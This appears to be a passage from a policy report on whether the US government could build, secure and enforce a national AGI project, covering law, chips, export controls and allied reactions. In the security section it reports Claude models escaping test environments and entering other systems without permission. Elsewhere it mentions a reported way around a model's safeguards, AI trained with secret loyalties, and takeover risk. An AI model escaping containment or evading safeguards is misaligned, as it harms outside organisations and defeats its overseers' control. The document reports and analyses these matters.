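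The announced agreements include no limits on training, no inspections and no promise to refrain from sabotage. They also do not specify what kind of AI project either country would treat as a threat to its survival. Beijing could not learn from an accident alert whether an American project had begun an intelligence explosion, which is what it would most need to know before deciding whether to attack.

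## Could a government build and run the project?

An American project that escaped sabotage would still need a government able to run it. Political scientists call a government's ability to carry out its decisions "state capacity". Here, that means being able to pay for the project, command the companies that now do the work, hire people who could easily work elsewhere, keep out foreign spies, and judge when the technology is becoming too dangerous. A government could do most of these well and still fail, because the leaders of a rich and well-guarded project might misread their own test results and build something they couldn't control.

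### Money and chips

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and its spending peaked in 1944 at around 0.4% of GDP. The Apollo programme peaked at a similar share in the mid-1960s, when NASA's whole budget was about 0.7% of GDP. Today, 0.4% of American GDP is about $125 billion a year.

Private companies already spend far more on AI than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned roughly $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it for AI. That total is about 2% of American GDP, or five times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

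In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how large a national project could get if the government pooled the country's AI chips and spent about 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year. By the end of 2027, it estimated, such a project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which is about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed and about two years ahead of the trend. But $244 billion is now well below what the companies spend by themselves, so most of the gain would have to come from pooling chips.

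Suppose four companies have equal computing power. A project that pooled it could do a training run four times as large as any one company could. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, that increase is equal to about 18 months of growth. The project would get this boost only once, and getting all of it would be hard, because the companies use different kinds of chips in data centres hundreds of miles apart.

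The government could also lose some of the money that pays for AI now. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. He adds that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved customers. A project that kept its best models secret would give up much of this income, and investors would have little reason to keep building data centres. Replacing $650 billion a year of investment would cost well over half as much as Congress spends on defence.

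The government would therefore mostly take over existing resources, unless Congress agreed to spend several times the share of GDP that it spent on Apollo. The government could also provide things that companies can't easily buy, such as faster permits for power stations, protection by intelligence agencies, and the authority to make competitors share their research.

### Forms of control and the law

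A government could take control in at least four ways:

| Form | What the government controls | Main legal basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | It owns the labs, chips and models | An act of Congress, with compensation | High cost, and staff can leave |
| Merged contractor | It is the main customer of one combined company | Contracts and relief from antitrust law | No competitor to turn to |
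| Public-private partnership | It funds and directs part of the work of several companies | Contracts, loans and share purchases | Companies may keep their best people on other work |
| Rules and purchasing | It sets conditions on what companies sell and to whom | Export controls, procurement law and priority orders | It can stop work more easily than direct it |

A US president probably can't nationalise the labs without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any law gave him the authority to do so. The ruling leaves Congress free to authorise a seizure. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law that Congress had passed the year before, and the government ran them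 until 1920.

Congress would also have to pay. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use, which normally means its market value. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so the requirement would probably cover model weights and training methods. Schneier (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recalls that people talked of trillion-dollar valuations when OpenAI and Anthropic filed to go public in June. Buying both at $1 trillion each would cost as much as 16 years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share, and would still leave out Google, whose AI laboratory is part of a company worth several trillion dollars. The price would fall if the market turned against AI, the situation Schneier's proposal addresses.

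The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law people most often mention as a shortcut. It lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before others, and it allows loans and purchases to expand production. These powers would be very useful for getting chips, turbines and transformers quickly. But the act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. It is also unclear whether the government could use the act to demand a product that doesn't exist yet, such as a version of a model retrained to stop refusing military requests.

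The United Launch Alliance, which Boeing and Lockheed Martin formed in 2006 by combining their rocket businesses, is a precedent for a merged contractor. Its launches were very reliable but expensive, and the government saved money once SpaceX could compete. A merged AI contractor might have no such competitor, because the merger would have absorbed the companies able to challenge it.

The Manhattan Project was closer to a partnership. The Army directed it, but DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant and the University of California managed Los Alamos. In a modern version, the government could also own part of a company involved. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised. A stake like that gives the government some influence, but it doesn't let officials choose which model to train.

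Keeping the research secret would require a new law. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. No comparable law covers AI. Writing one would be difficult because developers use the same methods to build dangerous models and ordinary chatbots, and researchers have already published many of those methods. Courts might also find that the law violated free speech, a question they have never settled even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

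Control through rules and purchasing is the easiest to start because it requires no new law. The Cato Institute (2026), arguing against government ownership, notes that procurement decisions can already affect whether an AI company can compete.

### Keeping the researchers

A law that lets the government seize a lab can't make its researchers stay. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of a leading lab, argues that a few specific people can decide whether a lab is at the frontier or in the middle of the pack. A researcher in the top 1% may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile. Many are already rich enough to leave over a matter of principle. Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it still hadn't regained a place among the top American labs.

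jhallard imagines what would happen if the government put increasing pressure on one company. It first demands an existing model without restrictions, then the newest model, and then a retrained version that no longer refuses certain work. Employees start working shorter hours and documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior people leave, investors mark the company down, and it can no longer afford the computing power it has promised to buy. The government rescues it with loan guarantees, and in return demands board seats and more classified work, which slow it further. In the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind.

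The scenario is invented, and it depends heavily on researchers having other labs to move to. If the government took over all the labs at once, researchers would have to go abroad or change fields to avoid working for it. A real emergency might attract people, as the war against Germany did in the 1940s. Anthropic was still one of the leading developers in late 2026, after months of conflict with the government. But its employees could see their company resisting, whereas in jhallard's scenario the worst damage comes after the company has given in.

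Most government salaries stop at around $200,000, but this is a smaller obstacle than it looks because contractors can pay more, and the government already uses them to run its nuclear weapons laboratories. Security clearances could exclude more people, because non-citizens can't normally get one. In a 2022 sample, the think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The Manhattan Project made exceptions for non-citizens. Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor two years before he became an American citizen, but the project also accepted Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.

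### One project or several?

Even a government that could combine the labs might do better to leave them separate. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers how centralisation would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. The benefit may be modest, because regulation could also slow the companies down, and competition has some good effects. It gives companies a reason to examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

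Centralising could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause. But China might respond by centralising too, and might be better at it. The American project could become bureaucratic and less inventive, or China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Pausing could also become harder politically, because a government that had merged the labs to beat China would struggle to explain why it was stopping.

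A single project would probably be better protected, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more help from intelligence agencies. It would also be a more tempting target, so foreign states might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than the separate companies would have been, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies.

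Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. Today, rival developers have the expertise to notice misconduct at a competitor and an incentive to expose it. They also have to sell good AI to the public to stay in business. A single project would lack both pressures and would work much more closely with one president. It could keep its best systems for itself, and someone inside could more easily train AI with a secret loyalty to one person. To reduce these risks, the government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or restrict the project's lobbying and media investments. But a powerful project could later drop such rules, so they would be a less reliable check than competition, which a company can't opt out of.

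Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is probably bad on balance, though they are very uncertain. They think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. One compromise would limit a central project to safety testing and the first, most expensive stage of training. The project would share near-frontier models with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

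Aschenbrenner, by contrast, supports a government project mainly because he expects it to have better security and to be subject to existing checks on power. Hadshar and Davidson accept that they could be wrong about security. They also put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, far lower than the AI Futures Project does. A reader who thinks the risk is much higher might reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

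Suppose a single project reduces the risk of AI takeover by a fifth and raises the risk of permanent dictatorship by three percentage points. If the takeover risk starts at 8%, the project removes only 1.6 points and makes a disaster more likely. If it starts at 50%, the project removes ten points and is well worth the extra danger. This assumes that centralisation reduces takeover risk at all, which Hadshar and Davidson doubt because centralisation might intensify the race with China.

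Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons to doubt another argument for designing a single project now, that one will come anyway. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. The government can work closely with developers through contracts without merging them. It could also stop one company from pulling too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

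### Security against other states

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report led by Sella Nevo, describes five levels of security for model weights, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations. The highest level would require isolated networks, very few copies of the weights, specially secured hardware, intensive vetting of staff, and outside experts who constantly try to break in. According to the report, this level was not yet achievable, and reaching it would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

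One important defence against theft of the model is to limit how much data can leave the building. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, takes up about 2.8 terabytes if each parameter needs one byte. If a data centre let out only ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 280 days to send out the whole model. But sending customers a billion answers a day, at two kilobytes each, would take two terabytes a day. A project therefore can't keep such a tight limit on its most secure building and also serve the public from there. It could sell weaker models from other buildings, but it would lose some of the income it needs.

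The companies are still far from this standard. Anthropic designed the stronger protections it introduced in May 2025 mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and excluded the most sophisticated state operations from their scope. In 2026 the leading companies also had trouble containing their own models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI reported similar incidents. Containing a model and keeping out spies are different problems, but both depend on knowing exactly which computers connect to which networks.

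Government control wouldn't automatically prevent the theft of model weights. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a huge number of secret files from the National Security Agency before he fled in 2013. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools, and within weeks North Korean hackers used one in a worldwide attack. The government is much better than the labs at vetting people and guarding buildings, but it has never had to protect a single file of a few terabytes that thousands of researchers needed to use every day.

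### What Washington has built so far

The Genesis Mission is the closest programme to a national project in name. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. It is an Energy Department effort to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That averages about $18 million a project. Even if the agencies spent it all in one year, the total would be less than 1% of the four technology companies' planned capital spending.

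The US government has mostly relied on voluntary cooperation to oversee the most advanced models. An executive order in June 2026 set up a process for developers to give officials up to 30 days of access to these models before release, according to the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group. The order explicitly avoided mandatory licensing. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the main companies had met officials at the White House and agreed on a voluntary framework for government reviews.

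OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the same day Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence". In the accord, too, the term simply means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Mascellino, the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent committee of the board responsible for fixing problems. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

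The language order might have a legal effect later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term. Congress could use such a definition in any future law giving the government more power over the technology.

Five days after the accord, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force*, 2026). They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence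 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). A president might ask these people to plan a national project, but the Force has no money to pay for one.

### The disputes with Anthropic

Two confrontations between the government and Anthropic in 2026 are better evidence of what the government can make a lab do. In July 2025, Anthropic became the first leading AI company allowed to run its models on classified government networks, according to Fried of the Hudson Institute. At first, the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

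In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI contracts to allow any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March, he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. jhallard adds that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms. The Economic Security Project recounts that Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and that OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused.

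Courts have reached different conclusions about the government's actions against Anthropic. Over the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported on 25 September that an appeals court in Washington had upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, in a case concerning a 2018 procurement law. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. The ruling lets the government refuse to buy Claude but doesn't require Anthropic to build a different version.

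The second confrontation was about the danger of the models themselves. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that could expose powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic said it couldn't identify foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

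The economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, writes in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that officials believed users had partly defeated Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix them. Anthropic denied both claims. Cowen thought the order could cripple AI progress, and he warned in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (2026) that such restrictions would push some countries towards China. That would damage any plan that relies on sharing American AI to win followers.

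The order's legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model as controlled technology in this way, and that it had said in published opinions since 2009 that remote use of software isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued. On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*.

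The government was able to shut down a leading model worldwide within a day, even on doubtful legal authority, because the company chose to comply immediately. It was much less able to intervene precisely. An order meant to cut off foreigners also cut off Americans, and the government withdrew it 18 days later. The episode also raises doubts about the government's ability to judge danger. The Commerce Department has a capable testing centre, CAISI, but another company raised the concern that led to the order, and the government and the developer still couldn't agree on whether the safeguards had failed.

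### Is this a national project?

As of late 2026, the United States has no national project. Private companies own the most advanced models, pay for them and decide what to train next. The Genesis Mission is a science programme, the accord is voluntary, and the Force coordinates what other bodies do. Of the four forms of control, current policy is closest to rules and purchasing, and the rules mostly depend on the companies' consent.

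That consent may matter a lot. Mayer Brown reports that in June another developer gave its new models to a small group of partners first because the government asked it to, though no law required this. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, asked Washington to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A government that wanted to coordinate a pause would find a good deal of support inside the companies, probably more than for a secret military project.

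To turn the present arrangement into a single-state project, the government would need a law, a way to replace private investment, and secure buildings that don't exist yet. The Manhattan Project took just under three years from the Army's takeover in 1942 to the first test, and it had wartime powers and no large industry to absorb. A project that began in 2027 on the same schedule would finish in 2030, the year by which Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to exist. If the intelligence explosion comes sooner, the government will have to rely on the companies' staff, security and judgement, whatever legal powers it has by then.

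## How would the winner stop others from building advanced AI?

A government that won the race would have to deny everyone else advanced chips, the machines that make them, model weights, research ideas and skilled people. It could control access to the chipmaking machines quite well, but it could do little to stop research ideas from spreading.

Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each one weighs more than 150 tonnes and needs the company's engineers to keep it running, so a government could account for all of them with Dutch help. This monopoly may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype machine, though it hadn't yet produced working chips.

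A handful of factories make the chips, but they produce them in large numbers. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, one family of these chips, in the third quarter of 2026. Most buyers want such chips for ordinary business, and one lorry can carry a thousand of them.

The winner would lose control of its model weights after a single leak, and even a very large model fits on a portable drive that costs a few hundred dollars. Ideas are harder to contain, because researchers can explain them in conversation and rivals can rediscover them. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they leave. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist it suspected of communism, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

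Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium and propose tracking them, securing model weights better, and building safeguards into the models. But their nonproliferation plan targets terrorists and small pariah states, which every great power wants to stop. A single-state winner would also have to stop the other great powers, so it would lose much of their help.

### The ladder of enforcement

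The winner could start with trade rules and move to harsher measures if they failed:

| Measure | What it can stop | Main cost | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Direct purchases of chips and chip-making machines | Lost sales, and a reason for rivals to make their own | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Licences for remote computing | Renting chips in other countries | Lost business and checks on customers | Data-centre companies and host governments |
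| Chip tracking | Smuggling of new chips | Buyers' fear of spying or remote shutdown | Chipmakers, and owners of older chips |
| Inspections | Forbidden training in known data centres | Exposure of commercial and military secrets | The inspected country |
| Sanctions | Trade and finance for a country that refuses | Higher prices and retaliation | Banks and other large economies |
| Covert disruption | One project, for a while | Escalation, and the need to repeat it | Few outsiders |
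| Force | Buildings and equipment | Deaths and possibly nuclear war | Sometimes allies with bases nearby |

The lower steps need many willing partners but the highest need very few, so a winner that had alienated its partners might turn to force sooner because it could do that alone. Without chip tracking or inspections, though, it might not know where to strike.

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This would reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to Beijing, but it wouldn't show what the chip was computing. It also wouldn't help with the millions of chips already in use that lack the feature.

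Sanctions work poorly against a country as important to world trade as China. In October 2025 China announced broad new limits on exports of rare earths, which many industries need. Within weeks China and the United States agreed to a truce, and the United States put a one-year hold on a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

### What chip controls have achieved

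The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but China has obtained large numbers of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggling in two ways. It added up alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which are reassuringly close, though both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. The alleged cases alone total almost 300,000.

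Other estimates are also uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute only to within a factor of ten. A winner that knew so little about its main rival's computing power couldn't safely conclude that the danger was over.

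Trade statistics support the view that large numbers of restricted chips are reaching China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) conclude in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

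Even a chip manufacturer can struggle to locate its chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia initially found about 86,000, but after visiting more warehouses it said it had identified substantially all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

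Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Renting was generally legal as long as the owner wasn't Chinese. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control agency confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences to receive advanced chips. This didn't stop the subsidiaries from using chips that others owned.

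The American rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026), the agency responsible, says it brings the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies only if the supplier knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly 760 H100s and applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the chips among buildings. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

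The rule has already had an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. But they point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule also depends on what suppliers know, and Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of smuggling cases that corporate compliance programmes failed to prevent.

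American policy has been inconsistent too. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have since entered mainland China.

Controls on chip-making have worked much better than controls on finished chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. The best place to enforce a ban is therefore probably the factory, before anyone can resell or rent out its chips.

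The controls seem to have set China back by months. Without smuggling, China would have had a third less computing power at the end of 2025, a gap that would take about five months to close at the worldwide growth rate of 2.5-fold a year. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind. If losing its overseas computing power did slow Moonshot's major releases from every six months to once a year, but its models were no further behind on release day, its average lag would grow by only about three months.

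### Copying and open-weight models

Chip controls do little to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's answers. To prevent it, American companies have to identify the customers doing this, then block them or reveal less of how their models reason. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the companies and the government tightening restrictions at the same time.

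Z.AI's case suggests that preventing distillation and restricting computing power reinforce each other. Safeguards against distillation had already helped delay its flagship model, and The Business Times reports that the new computing limits could push the release into 2027. But these constraints also gave Z.AI a strong reason to make its models more efficient, and it has released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models roughly three or four times its size.

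Open-weight models are a much larger obstacle. Their users don't need to train a model from scratch, and they can remove many of the safeguards with a little extra training. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says an open model that stayed four months behind the best American ones would put the United States "on a clock for every defensive operation", because every terrorist and hostile state would get each new capability four months later. A winner would have to stop such releases, including those by its own companies and allies, before the models became dangerous.

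Leicht doubts that followers could keep up if they couldn't see what the leader's best models do. Some followers depend on imitating those models, so a winner that kept them private could slow these followers considerably. But the winner would also give up sales and have much less to offer countries that had accepted restraint in return for access.

### A threshold that keeps moving

Suppose a winner bans a certain level of AI that costs $10 billion to train today. Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year, and that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of training an equally capable model about fourfold a year. If a small state can spend $100 million on a training run and a company can spend $10 million, they could afford the banned model after:

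| Yearly fall in training cost | Small state ($100 million) | Company ($10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 4-fold | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |

The threefold row also covers the case where controls stop outsiders from getting cheaper computing power but better algorithms keep spreading. Such controls would delay the small state by less than a year. Making chips more expensive would delay it even less. Smuggled servers can cost up to twice the manufacturer's price, but if the whole cost falls fourfold each year, doubling it adds only six months.

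A winner could do more by limiting how many chips anyone can gather in one place, but this limit would also have to keep falling. If a banned training run needs 100,000 chips today, better algorithms alone would reduce that to about 1,200 after four years and 140 after six. Inspectors would have more trouble finding 140 chips, which fit in an ordinary server room, than a building with 100,000.

These figures may make enforcement look harder than it would be. They hold only if outsiders learn the new methods, which a secretive winner could delay, and some improvements may work only in very large training runs. The cost of a single run also excludes staff, failed experiments and data centres. Leicht guesses that a coalition of middle-sized powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive model. But that estimate is for reaching a moving frontier, and a ban would have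 to stop even people willing to reach a fixed, dangerous level years later.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price users pay to reach a given benchmark score with existing models has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. This trend is weak evidence of when a small state could train its own model, but it matters a great deal after a leak, because a thief skips the cost of training.

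### Nuclear weapons after 1949

The United States has tried to prevent the spread of a dangerous technology before. "Strategies of Inhibition" (Francis Gavin, 2015) argues that stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons was one of the main aims of American strategy, alongside containing the Soviet Union and opening up the world economy. The United States used treaties, promises of protection, sanctions, sabotage and threats of force, with both allies and enemies.

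American pressure often stopped allies from pursuing nuclear weapons. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium, American officials threatened the whole security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. In 1988, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and the American government made Taiwan shut down its weapons work. Both governments relied on American protection against a dangerous neighbour, which gave the United States leverage over them that it has never had over China.

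The Nonproliferation Treaty made cheating easier to define and, through inspections, riskier to attempt. But inspectors could miss a great deal. In the 1960s, before the treaty, Israel let Americans visit its reactor at Dimona but hid the underground plant where it separated plutonium. Iraq joined the treaty and ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites that inspectors visited. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more people and money into the secret work. It took a war in 1991 and years of intrusive inspections to end the programme.

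Pakistan's nuclear program is probably the most useful warning for a state trying to stop others from building advanced AI. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a contractor to a European uranium company, took the company's centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. The United States, the state best able to punish the leak, imposed sanctions on Pakistan but waived them in the 1980s because it wanted Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

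Seven of today's nine nuclear powers built their first bomb after the American monopoly ended in 1949. That is fewer than many people feared, and the world has survived each failure to stop a country from getting the bomb. If superintelligence is as decisive as supporters of the single-state plan believe, the winner might have to stop every attempt by others to build it.

Chips may be easier to control than nuclear materials. Many countries have uranium, and Pakistan enriched it with parts from ordinary industrial suppliers, whereas almost nobody can make an advanced AI chip. Software is much harder to control, because a thief with a model's weights can copy them without limit and run them on chips already in wide use.

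### Leaks or surveillance

A weak monitoring regime might stop the next very large data centre but miss a stolen model, a smuggled shipment of chips or a better algorithm. A strong one would require the winner to know who owns every large group of chips and what those chips are running, even in countries that never agreed to be monitored. As the computing power needed to build advanced AI fell, inspectors would have to cover many thousands of sites instead of a few hundred, eventually including universities and small companies.

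Bostrom considered an extreme version of this problem in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He argued that if an invention let small groups destroy civilisation, people might need extremely effective policing to survive, perhaps with constant surveillance of everyone. He also warned that such powers could serve a tyrant. In a single-state plan, one government would hold these powers over the whole world. Any company or country that tried to hide its research from that government would look like one building a forbidden AI.

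Barnett and Scher list an open research question: what could control AI development besides restrictions on computing power and better security? A winner could try to slow the fall in the cost of building advanced AI by restricting research into better algorithms or by halting production of new AI chips. Restricting research means policing ideas, which governments do badly. Halting chip production is more practical because so few factories make the chips, but the winner would have to give up new chips as well or ask everyone to trust it with the only growing supply.

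The winner could also plan for the ban to last only a few years, while it used its own AI to prepare vaccines, repair vulnerable software and protect other countries from attack. That would require much less surveillance than a permanent ban. But the defences would have to be ready before people the winner couldn't find could afford to build the forbidden AI. In the fourfold example, a company could afford it in about five years, and anyone with a million dollars could in less than seven.

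## How would middle powers and poorer countries respond?

A winner that wanted to track every chip and inspect every data centre would need help from countries that had lost the race or never entered it. Some are middle powers, such as Britain, Japan and Brazil, which can't match the United States or China but have enough wealth or industry to matter to both. Many others are too poor to build advanced AI and will mostly use what richer countries offer them.

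### Balancing, bandwagoning and hedging

A weaker country can balance against a stronger one by arming itself or finding allies. It can also bandwagon, which means joining the stronger side, or hedge by keeping ties with both sides.

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states balance against the state that seems most threatening, which isn't always the most powerful. How threatening a state seems depends on its total resources, its proximity, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions appear. This helps explain why most rich countries sided with the United States in the Cold War even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union. The Soviet army was nearer, and Soviet intentions looked worse. Walt studied Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 and found much more balancing than bandwagoning, which means siding with the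 threatening state. He thought weak states with no useful allies were the most likely to bandwagon.

A country with superintelligence would have more resources and a greater ability to attack, and distance offers little protection against hackers. Other countries would therefore have to judge it mainly by its intentions. It would look especially threatening if it cut off customers without warning, used their dependence to win unrelated disputes, or claimed their territory.

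The United States has recently given its allies reasons to worry on all three counts. According to Chatham House, in February 2025 the Trump administration threatened to turn off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network to get a minerals deal. Later threats against Greenland made Europeans more worried about relying on American technology. In a March 2026 poll, 86% of Europeans thought it plausible that the American government could cut off their access to critical technology.

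The June order against Anthropic added to these fears. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that American officials hadn't seriously considered how the order would affect allies. Walt's theory is about hostile intentions, but a government that controls something every other country needs can be nearly as frightening if it is indifferent to them.

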